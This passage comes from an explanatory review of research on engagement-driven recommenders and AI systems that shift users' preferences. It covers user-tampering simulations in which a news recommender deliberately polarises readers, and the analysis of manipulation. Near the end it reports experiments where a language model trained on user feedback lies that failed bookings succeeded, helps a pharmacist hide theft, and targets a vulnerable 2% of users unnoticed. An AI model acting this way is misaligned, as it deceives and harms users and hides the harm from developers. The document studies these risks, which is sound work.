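A real company would probably see a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop, because people differ in what else they could be doing. Someone with *W* = 1.2 would quit at a *p* of about 0.71. People with better alternatives leave first, while sessions keep getting longer among those who remain. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms track how many people come as well as how long they stay. If fewer people come but they stay longer, the content is probably the kind that holds people's attention while leaving them worse off.

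### When engagement is a good guide

A platform controls *p*, *q* and *v* only through features of its content, such as topic or length, and each choice of features produces some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the platform's content manifold. They prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best content available, it has either a higher *p*, or both a higher *q* and a lower *v*.

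The second possibility is that longer use lowers welfare even without impulse. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With *p* = 0, content with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9 gives sessions of 10 videos with a total worth of +5. If the company pads the content so that *v* falls to 1.2 and *q* rises to 0.95, sessions double to 20 videos, but their total worth falls to +4.

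A higher *p* is not always bad either, because a more gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose *v* starts at 1.5 and increases by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to *p*, with *q* still at 0.9. Welfare then rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5, then falls, reaching zero at about *p* = 0.9. Session length rises throughout, so longer sessions indicate higher welfare only up to *p* = 0.5, and session length alone doesn't show where that point is.

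Engagement works well when no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. If *p* never exceeds a ceiling *P*, and *v* always stays within *d* of a typical value *v*₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2*dL* + *P*(*v*₀ + *d*)/(1 − *P*),

where *L* is the length of the session that would be best for the user. With *v*₀ = 1.5, *d* = 0.05, *P* = 0.1 and *L* = 10, the loss is at most about 1.2, compared with a best session worth roughly 5. With *P* = 0.9, the limit is about 15, which guarantees nothing useful. So the case for engagement depends on facts about the content, and a company can't establish those facts by measuring engagement more precisely.

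### What a platform could do to find out

Surveys could distinguish the two feeds that both average 19 videos. On the compulsive feed, each additional video lowers a session's average worth by 0.25, and a 19-video session is worth −4. On the more interesting feed, each additional video adds about 0.5 in all but the shortest sessions, and a 19-video session is worth about +7.8. If people who stayed longer report being less satisfied, that is a warning sign. The company could also ask users how many videos they had wanted to watch. The average answer would be 10 of the 19 on the compulsive feed and 18 on the more interesting one.

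Survey answers are much scarcer than behavioural data, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them to learn for which kinds of content engagement reliably indicates welfare. They also warn against minimising unwanted use alone, because a person who never visits has no unwanted use, and some may be worth accepting if the content that causes it is also better.

Another test is to interrupt people. If many of them leave at a suggested break, that would suggest the impulsive self had been keeping them there. The model treats the break as an item with a low *p*, a low *v* and a high *q*, and mixing items into a feed averages their parameters. If one item in ten is a break that has no value, never triggers the impulse and never satisfies the user's interest, the compulsive feed improves from −4 to −0.4, while the original feed gets slightly worse, from +4 to +3.1. Autoplay has the opposite effect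 to a break, because it makes the considered self less likely to regain control.

A field experiment suggests that this account of breaks is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a major short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night and overall use both rose, and the increase lasted. The paper's explanation is that the campaign changed what people saw, and their reactions gave the recommender new information that helped it match videos to them more successfully. Kleinberg and colleagues had assumed that the content does not update in response to the user. The study measured engagement but not welfare, so the extra use could have been overrun, real interest or a mixture.

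Kleinberg and colleagues also studied menus, where the user picks the next video from several suggestions. More options give the considered self more to choose from, but also make it more likely that at least one appeals to the impulsive self. If each thumbnail does so with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five options and 89% with ten. Maximising engagement tends to produce longer menus than are best for the user, but not always, because a wary user may respond to a longer menu by becoming choosier and leaving sooner.

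### How far ahead users must look

The user in this model can only stay or leave, but real users can also try to train the feed, for example by skipping things they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how much foresight this takes.

In this model, the considered self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self determines for how long. Of the two kinds of content, everyone spends longer on the tempting kind, but some users get more out of the other. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers each user's type from what they accept and refuse. In one of Shirali's examples, a user wants calm music to work to but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. If most listeners are happy to hear the singer for hours, the service will play the singer by default.

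Suppose a tempting song is worth 8 to this listener and a calm one 10. By accepting what comes, the listener gets 8 every time. By refusing the first song, they get nothing for now and 10 from then on. If they value each step at γ times the one before, refusing is better when 10γ is greater than 8, so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which here must be longer than 5. In general, it must be longer than

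*r*(*b*)/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)),

where *r*(*a*) is the worth of the tempting item and *r*(*b*) the worth of the better one. If the tempting song were worth 9, the listener would need a horizon of more than 10 steps, and if it were worth 5, more than 2. Small differences therefore take the most patience to correct, although less is at stake in each of them. A listener with too short a horizon accepts every tempting song, and the algorithm never learns that they would have been better off with something else.

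This requirement applies when the behaviour of other users determines what the algorithm does by default. A group that makes up a large enough share of users can steer the algorithm without special foresight, so the requirement falls more heavily on people with minority tastes.

A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Without the button, the listener has to refuse the tempting song altogether to send the algorithm a clear message. With it, they can still listen some of the time. Suppose the effort of pressing counts as a loss of 1, and tempting songs keep people listening twice as long as calm ones. The listener can then accept the song almost half the time without encouraging the algorithm to play more like it. That makes the first step worth about 3 instead of 0, and the horizon they need falls from 5 steps to 3.5. If the effort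 counted as a loss of 4 or more, the button would not help. X's "not interested" button could work this way.

Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users have to discover what content is worth to them while the system is still learning how they behave, which probably makes steering it harder than the formula implies. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. Shirali describes a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. A client would have to accept some less comforting conversations now to get a more useful chatbot later. The company could remove much of this burden by maximising something other than engagement.

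### Temptation and what people would do otherwise

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, shift attention from how long people stay to which item they choose. They also give more weight to what people would do if they were not on the platform. Each item has some enrichment, which is whatever the user really wants to get out of it, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest value of

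λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs between people. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

One of the three once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where they had fewer alternatives. If a service recommends only enriching things, people may do something else instead.

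The examples in the table come from Anwar and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. The user has a λ of 0.25 and is tempted by online gambling.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Combined pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Informational video on language models | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |

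If the platform recommends the informational video, the user gambles and gets a payoff of 1. Cat videos keep them from gambling but give them only 2. The science show gives them 6, so it is the best recommendation. But if the platform offers both the show and the cat videos, the user picks the cat videos and gets 2. In standard models an extra option can't hurt, because the user can ignore it. Here it lowers the user's payoff by 4, and a sufficiently tempting and worthless item could lower it by any amount.

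For a student who should be preparing for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing at all. Anwar and colleagues consider a platform that knows all these quantities except which alternative is available at a given moment. They prove that its best strategy is simply to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user goes elsewhere.

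They simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items and outside alternatives. Their method gave users more enrichment than four simpler ones, including ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings. When the platform's content was more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings, because it kept people away from worse activities. This supports a limited defence of engagement, since longer use can be good for someone who would otherwise be gambling. When the platform's content was less enriching and more tempting than the alternatives, the simpler methods mostly drew people away from better activities.

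The team also used film ratings from the MovieLens website, but these don't record which recommended films people decided not to watch. The researchers therefore generated those choices, assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, fitted their model and simulated users who behaved as it predicted. Their method performed best again, which shows that it works if people behave as the model predicts, but not whether they do. Anwar and colleagues add that their results apply better to services such as YouTube and Netflix than to social networks, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing.

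### Addiction theory applied to short videos

The models so far leave out a central feature of addiction, which is that past use changes how much a person gets from the next dose. Economists represent this with a stock of past consumption that builds up with use and fades over time. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a model of this kind to viewing records from two datasets. One covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million interactions, and the other covers 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. Their equation is

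utility = *aC* − ½*bC*² + *wCT*,

where *C* is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and *T* is the stock of earlier viewing in the same session. A positive *w* means that earlier viewing raises the return on watching more, and the team treats it as the strength of addiction.

They found a positive *w* in both datasets. Utility rose during a session, peaked after an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other, and then declined as people tired. Records from the shopping site Taobao showed almost no such pattern. On a service with mixed content, the pattern lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video. *w* was close to zero among people who rarely watched short videos and highest among moderate users. The heaviest users had a moderate *w* and longer-lasting episodes.

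These results don't measure welfare. The team had no reports of how people felt, so they defined "utility" as the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched. A positive *w* means roughly that people who have been watching tend to click on and finish more videos. Compulsion would produce this pattern, but so would a recommender that found good videos as the session went on. Some relationship is also likely from the start because watch time appears on both sides of the equation. With the team's discount rate, each successive video in the stock counts a tenth as much as the one before it, so a single video usually makes up most of the "accumulated" viewing.

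Xu and colleagues conclude that young people are more susceptible. For users with a positive *w*, they report figures of 35.9% for young, 34.1% for middle-aged and 30.0% for older people. These add up to 100%, so they seem to be each age group's share of those users. Without the age mix of all users, we can't tell from these shares which group is most at risk.

The team then trained a language model to imitate the viewers and tested feeds with a more varied mix of topics. The simulated peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and *w* became negative. Variety may well interrupt compulsive viewing, but a feed of videos that people liked less could have produced the same result. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that companies could use such a simulator to keep adults watching without tiring them.

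Even strong evidence of addiction in this economic sense would not show that people were acting against their interests, because the theory assumes that consumers are rational, foresee the effects of today's use and maximise lifetime utility. Concluding that longer use lowers welfare requires a further premise about mistakes or self-control.

### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that premise. They acknowledge that one could say a person simply has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the considered self's preferences as the "actual" ones. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) make a similar judgement in *Human bias in algorithm design*, where they argue that when psychological biases affect people's choices, algorithms that learn from behaviour fail to reflect their preferences. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024) raises the underlying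 question of whether the satisfaction of giving in to temptation should count towards a person's well-being.

In the worked example, suppose each video in the overrun gives Ana some enjoyment *e* that does count. A session on the compulsive feed is then worth −4 + 9*e*, which is positive once *e* passes about 0.44, so a fairly modest allowance for idle pleasure makes the session worthwhile. But a session on the original feed is worth 4 + *e*, which remains better until *e* reaches 1, the full value of what Ana is giving up. The claim that the compulsive feed is worse for her than the original is therefore much more robust than the claim that she would be better off never opening the app.

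There are good reasons to side with the considered self when someone regularly regrets how they spent their evenings, or tries to set limits and fails. Economists have estimated how common such self-control problems are. The case is weaker when the considered self is merely high-minded and silly videos really are what Ana needs after a night shift.

Other simplifications matter less. Kleinberg and colleagues checked a version in which interest fades gradually instead of ending all at once, and users in the model behaved in much the same way. They also hold the user's tastes fixed, which excludes preference shift. In the example of padded instructional videos, longer use lowers welfare even though the user has only one self, so that result doesn't depend on any view about the self.

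## Simulations in which the system changes the user or society

Several teams have built simulations in which users' tastes can change. They specify how simulated users respond to what they see and how it changes them, then train a system on those users to find which policy earns the most reward.

### Why planning ahead matters

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. At first he hates them, and showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that counts only Bob's next reaction leaves him alone. Showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 over two steps, the same as doing nothing, and 100 over three. A system that plans at least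 three steps ahead therefore gets the most reward by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a permanent change in a predictable setting. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best average available without it, the change is worthwhile over a sufficiently long horizon, however much reward is lost at first. A change that initially loses *C* in reward and adds *d* to every later step makes up the loss after *C*/*d* steps.

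A system with a short horizon has less to gain from changing people, and it can't carry out a plan that takes longer than its horizon. But it may do other damage, such as recommending clickbait, which gets a good reaction now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that counts only the next reaction picks clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A system with a short horizon can also change people by accident. Ana's feed might keep making her angrier even though it never selected a post for that effect.

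### User tampering in a news recommender

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender would learn to change its users as a means to higher reward. They define user tampering using a causal chain in which a recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, which determine later reward. Tampering is *learnable* if the system could raise its expected reward by shifting those opinions. The system *exploits* tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

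In the simulation, the system recommends 30 political articles in a row to one user. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns a reward of 1. The team trained the system on five users. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other types, while the "centrist" user starts with 40% for centrist articles and 20% for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a factor that averages above 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Left-wing articles likewise raise right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing ones. This rule simplifies findings by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

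Suppose the factor is always 1.1, an invented figure. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article lowers expected clicks on that recommendation by 0.3 and raises them by 0.04 on every left-wing recommendation that follows, so it increases the expected total whenever at least eight recommendations remain. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

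Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much total reward will follow from each choice in each situation. With left-wing users, the trained system went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although few of them got clicks.
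3. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now keener on them.

It did the reverse with right-wing users, and treated four users who were not in its training the same way. The centrist was the exception, because nothing in this simulation changes a centrist's opinions. Attempts to change them would not have benefited the system, so it mostly recommended what the user already liked.

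A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy even though other policies did about as well. But the cruder system also polarised users, without planning to, because about three of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side.

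Researchers had already proposed remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these don't help when a recommender changes its users. They work only if the user's hidden opinions don't affect what the system observes next, and a recommender learns about its users from those effects. One remedy that might carry over is to model the user's tastes at the start and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts, so that changing the user wouldn't increase its reward. But if the user later became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep making recommendations based on their old tastes.

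### Penalising departures from "safe shifts"

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a way to allow for such natural change. A neural network learns from records of past use how people's tastes respond to what they see. Before releasing a new recommender, designers can use the network to predict how it would alter those tastes. They also list *safe shifts*, which are changes they have no particular reason to distrust, and penalise the recommender for causing shifts that differ from these.

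The paper uses two safe shifts. One is no change, and the other is the change that would occur if users saw random items, which stands in for how their tastes would develop without a recommender. The penalty depends on how much less users would have valued the items they chose if their tastes had followed the safe shift.

In the simulation, a taste is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130°. They gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to serve well. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° also choose more predictably, so it is easier to get engagement from them. The table shows the results over a session. The middle columns give the value of the same chosen items under users' initial tastes and under the tastes they would have had with a random feed.

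| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the next reaction | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Counts the next reaction, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%. The system did this by gathering users in one small region of the circle, where they chose items that would have had negative value to them under their old tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

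The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement. The paper describes the loss as slight, but the penalised planner got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, which few companies would call slight. The penalised planner's high sum is also unsurprising, because it was trained to maximise that sum. In a harder test, it was trained only on the neural network's predictions, which are all that designers would have in practice, and its true sum was still 15.52. The network was less reliable for evaluating the recommenders. It ranked the two correctly, but it estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised planner trained on the same predictions, whose true sum was 3.36.

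The paper acknowledges choosing a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes. It also acknowledges that its list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will discourage some changes that would have been good for the user. A random feed is also an awkward benchmark, because it influences people even though it has no goal, and hardly anyone would choose to use one.

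Ignoring preference shift can also make a safety measure useless. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, who include researchers at Meta, consider a platform that never recommends harmful items, although users can find them elsewhere. Let *c* be the chance that the user clicks on a recommendation, and *h* the chance that something they find for themselves is harmful. A platform that maximises clicks minus a penalty λ for harm is maximising

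*c* − λ(1 − *c*)*h* = (1 + λ*h*)*c* − λ*h*.

If tastes are fixed, so is *h*, and the expression is highest when *c* is highest. The platform then does what it would have done without the penalty, however large λ is. In Chee and colleagues' full model, users' tastes move towards whatever they pick. A harmless film that resembles harmful ones can then raise *h*, so the penalty can change what the platform does. They tested this on simulated users based on real film ratings, and used parental-guidance notes to decide which films were harmful. Methods that allowed for changing tastes did up to 77% better than simpler ones at combining clicks with low harm.

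### Habits and loneliness

Two simulations from 2026 deal with people's habits and emotional state. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate a user who chooses partly by habit and partly by planning. The recommender is a bandit, a simple learner that favours whatever has worked recently and does not plan ahead. It gets +1 when the user accepts an item and −1 when they reject it.

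Most users who found the majority of content addictive ended up choosing short-term rewards too often, which the team classifies as addicted behaviour. Users who found most content non-addictive gradually left the platform and did healthier things. Few people in either group settled into moderate use. So a recommender without foresight can produce compulsive use in people who are prone to it. The team then added a second module with the opposite reward, which rose when users stayed away and fell when they stayed too long. At first, many users quit altogether. When both modules learned from every interaction, moderate use became more common and addicted behaviour fell substantially.

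*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, simulates a user whose loneliness drifts over time. Comfort brings short-term relief, but repeated comfort causes harm that accumulates. Agents trained on engagement learned to give immediate relief without improving the user's underlying state. An agent rewarded for long-term well-being should improve that state.

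This simulation illustrates how engagement and well-being can conflict, but it can't show how often they do, because it assumes that repeated comfort is harmful. A different model might assume that comfort gives a lonely person the confidence to ring a friend. The two objectives would then conflict much less, at least until the person had enough friends and stopped using the product.

### A toy society

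The simulations so far treat each user separately. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a network of people who affect one another. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, and each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1, so defection has a negative externality. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. They can also try to replace a neighbour who defects, and the recommender suggests the replacement.

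Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise the number of replacements, as a measure of engagement, and others to maximise the number of cooperators at the end. These goals conflict because people surrounded by cooperators have no reason to ask for new neighbours. In networks of 10, 100 and 500 people, the best recommenders for engagement left few cooperators. In a network of 30, the best one left about half the population cooperating, possibly because requests also stop when defection has taken over and the simulation ends, so a recommender may get more requests by keeping some cooperators.

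Carvalho then let recommenders compete in networks of 1,000 people, who could copy a more successful neighbour's choice of recommender. Training systems at that size would have taken too much computation, so the simulation used simple rules instead. The rule representing the engagement recommender suggested people at random, and the rule representing the "aligned" one suggested random cooperators. Without a recommender, people looked for new partners among their neighbours' neighbours.

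| Society | Cooperators at the end | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0% | 33,934 |
| Engagement stand-in only | 6% | 71,487 |
| Aligned stand-in only | 52% | 34,542 |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned at the start | 47% | 417,636 |

In the last row, the aligned recommender spread from 10% of people to more than half. When the engagement stand-in was introduced to 10% of a society that otherwise had no recommender, its share fell to 7.5%. Carvalho concludes that real engagement-driven services must have won their users some other way, and suggests that a recommender trained under competition might learn to serve people well until it was dominant and then exploit them.

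The mixed society also had nearly six times as many replacements as the one with only the engagement stand-in. Using the stand-in alone was therefore far from the most engaging arrangement possible, and high engagement was compatible with a fairly cooperative society. The conflict between engagement and cooperation also depends on what counts as engagement. In this model, people turn to the recommender only when they are unhappy with a neighbour, while people open real feeds for pleasure as well. Switching to a rival service is also harder than copying a neighbour.

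### From a simulation to a product

Simulations can show that an incentive to change users exists under stated assumptions, and that ordinary learning methods can find a policy that acts on it. They can't show that this happens in a particular product. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why a system might never act on an incentive, including too little data, too little training, and settling on a policy that is good but not the best. To rule these out, Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy. Recommenders in industry mostly use neural-network versions, which have no such guarantee, and must choose among far more than the three sources in that simulation.

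For a real system to learn the tampering policy, real readers would also have to respond as the simulation assumes. If right-wing articles made left-wing readers more moderate, or had no effect on them, the second phase of the policy would lose clicks, and a system trained on those readers would not learn the policy.

The product must also be optimized for long-term results. X's published formula contains no term for how a post will affect the viewer's tastes next month, but YouTube and Meta have done prominent work on recommenders that plan for long-term engagement. Long-term optimization could also happen indirectly with a formula like X's. If staff test different weights for several weeks and keep the ones that increase return visits, they may select weights that change users in profitable ways. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues studied a similar effect in a method that trains many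 versions of a system side by side.

Experiments on live services, such as those on the political effects of X's feed, can detect a change in users. To find out whether the system learned to cause that change because doing so increased its reward, researchers would also need to know how the company trained the system.

### Whose preferences count?

In most of these simulations, the researchers decided in advance which outcomes were bad. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper examines how a designer could decide. In their example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Suppose the assistant has meanwhile soothed her worries about her health, because she gives higher ratings when she is relaxed. Alice is now truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her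 earlier.

One answer is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This is appealing because Alice lives through each moment with the preferences she has then. Recommenders that maximise total engagement roughly follow this rule, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. But a system that follows this rule would also convert Bob.

Another is to judge everything by the preferences the person ends up with, because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. This gives a system even more freedom to influence them, since their earlier objections no longer count. Converting Bob is now worthwhile for the system after a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training language models on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so the model can get a higher rating by persuading them that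 the answer is good.

Using the preferences a person had at the start seems safer because the system can't change what they wanted then, but people sometimes need to change. If a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Similarly, the system will keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one when it learns his preferences.

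Judging a system by users' initial preferences doesn't even remove the incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an assistant encourages him and he becomes one, he will hate it. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he becomes.

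The paper considers five more rules:

| What the system should aim for | Problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the preferences the person would have developed without it | It can't help people improve on how they would have developed, and it may still push the poet into poetry |
| Satisfy current preferences without altering how they develop | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Get the best next reaction | It still favours clickbait, and it can't do tasks that need planning |
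| Satisfy one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and satisfying it may change the person's preferences into different ones |
| Do only what every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | A single objecting version can block something useful |

Considered preferences would be a natural choice for the fourth rule, but designers would first have to find out what they are. Carroll and colleagues propose the fifth rule themselves. Its advantage is that it permits influence, which is the main purpose of a tutor or a therapist, as long as no version of the person would rather have been left alone. In Bob's case only inaction passes, which seems right. But the rule considers every version of the person that the system *could* produce. A system with great power over people could produce some very strange versions, and an objection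 from any one of them would rule out help that the actual person wants.

Any rule of this kind can fail to distinguish good influence from bad, because both can produce the same rewards. Suppose Bob hates his first piano lessons, scoring them −100, and later loves playing, scoring it +100. The rewards match those in the conspiracy example, but most people would be glad that someone had made him practise. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer may depend on facts that the reward functions leave out.

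Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and question whether people have an untouched set of preferences to protect. They cite research in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. After a difficult choice, people also tend to value the chosen option more, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. In such cases, asking someone what they want partly creates the answer. Kanwal and Tran add that societies deliberately shape preferences and regard this as legitimate. Schools try to make children fair and tolerant, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

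They would accept influence if the resulting changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and if they leave the person more capable. Requiring endorsement raises the original question again, because both the contented Alice and the converted Bob might endorse what happened to them. Requiring that the changes be well informed is more useful, because it would count against Bob's conversion if the theories are false and against soothing Alice if her health really is at risk, but would not rule out piano lessons.

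Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight rules but are cautiously optimistic. They think AI assistants might be able to help people in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences count, since people already help friends, pupils and patients without one. This is reasonable for an assistant that a person can argue with and dismiss. But human helpers usually haven't learned their methods by trying things on millions of people and keeping whatever got the best reaction.

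### When influence is manipulation

There is no agreed definition of manipulation, even for manipulation of one person by another. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues reviews four criteria used in existing definitions.

A system has an **incentive** to influence a person if doing so earns it more reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did, although it is often unclear what the diagram should contain. A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating text from the internet.

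A system shows **intent** when its behaviour results from something like planning how its influence will serve its objective, which doesn't require a mind. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering uses a similar comparison, between the learned policy and one learned where influence is impossible. Such tests are easier to run in a simulation than in a product, where no one can switch off a feed's effect on its users.

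Influence is covert when the person doesn't know that the system is trying to influence them, or doesn't know how, and so can't consent or resist. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from open persuasion. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is an unreliable test, because they may misunderstand the system or say yes just because someone asked. Most people don't know how their feed works, so under a broad definition nearly all recommendation is covert.

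**Harm** means that the person would have been better off without the influence. To apply this criterion, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. The work on safe shifts used a random feed for this purpose. Some definitions don't require harm. For example, countries that register people as organ donors unless they opt out get many more donors, partly because opting out takes effort. Someone can think this is a good policy and still object that it works by bypassing people's judgement.

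A good tutor whose pay depends on exam results meets the first two criteria, since she gains by changing her pupil and plans how to do it, but the pupil knows what she is doing and benefits from it. The tampering recommender also meets the first two, and its effect on readers would be covert in most real feeds. It is harder to say whether it harms them, because the simulation records that users click more on articles from their own side but does not measure whether their lives get worse as a result.

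## Training experiments on language models

The recommenders in those simulations chose from a short list of items. A language model has many more ways to win users' approval, because it can write almost anything and reads what users say about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what can happen when developers train on that approval. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers.

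### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

The team built four settings:

- In *therapy talk*, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants encouragement to carry on.
- In *booking assistance*, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see.
- In *action advice*, a user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
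- In *political questions*, a user asks about a contested topic in a way that reveals their own opinion.

A language model played each user and rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 10, so no real person gave feedback. In every round, the team counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the assistant to produce more answers like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then collected new conversations with the updated assistant. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The process is much like a company retraining a chatbot every week on its users' reactions.

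The assistant's behaviour got worse within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant calls her plan clever and tells her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody notices. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When people asked for advice, it left out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. It also agreed with even the most extreme political opinions. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

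Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*. They distinguish it from tampering because the assistant exploits what users already approve of, without needing to change their preferences. These conversations had only one or two turns, so the assistant didn't need to plan far ahead. A short horizon limits a recommender's incentive to change people, but it did not prevent feedback gaming. When the team tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the assistant did not become noticeably more harmful.

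### Singling out 2% of users

Not everyone in the therapy setting would realistically reward bad advice, so the team divided users into a vulnerable group, who gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and a larger group, who preferred sensible advice. The assistant also received notes on each user, similar to those an assistant keeps in memory. For vulnerable users, the notes mentioned traits such as being easily led.

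Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. Some hypothetical ratings show why training rewards this behaviour.

| Users | Rating for encouragement | Rating for honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (2%) | 9 | 5 |
| Others (98%) | 3 | 8 |

An assistant that gives everyone honest advice averages 7.94, and one that encourages everyone averages 3.12. One that tells the two groups apart averages 8.02, so training favours it. But this average is only 1% higher than the honest assistant's, and a developer watching it would have no reason to suspect that the assistant was now harming one user in fifty.

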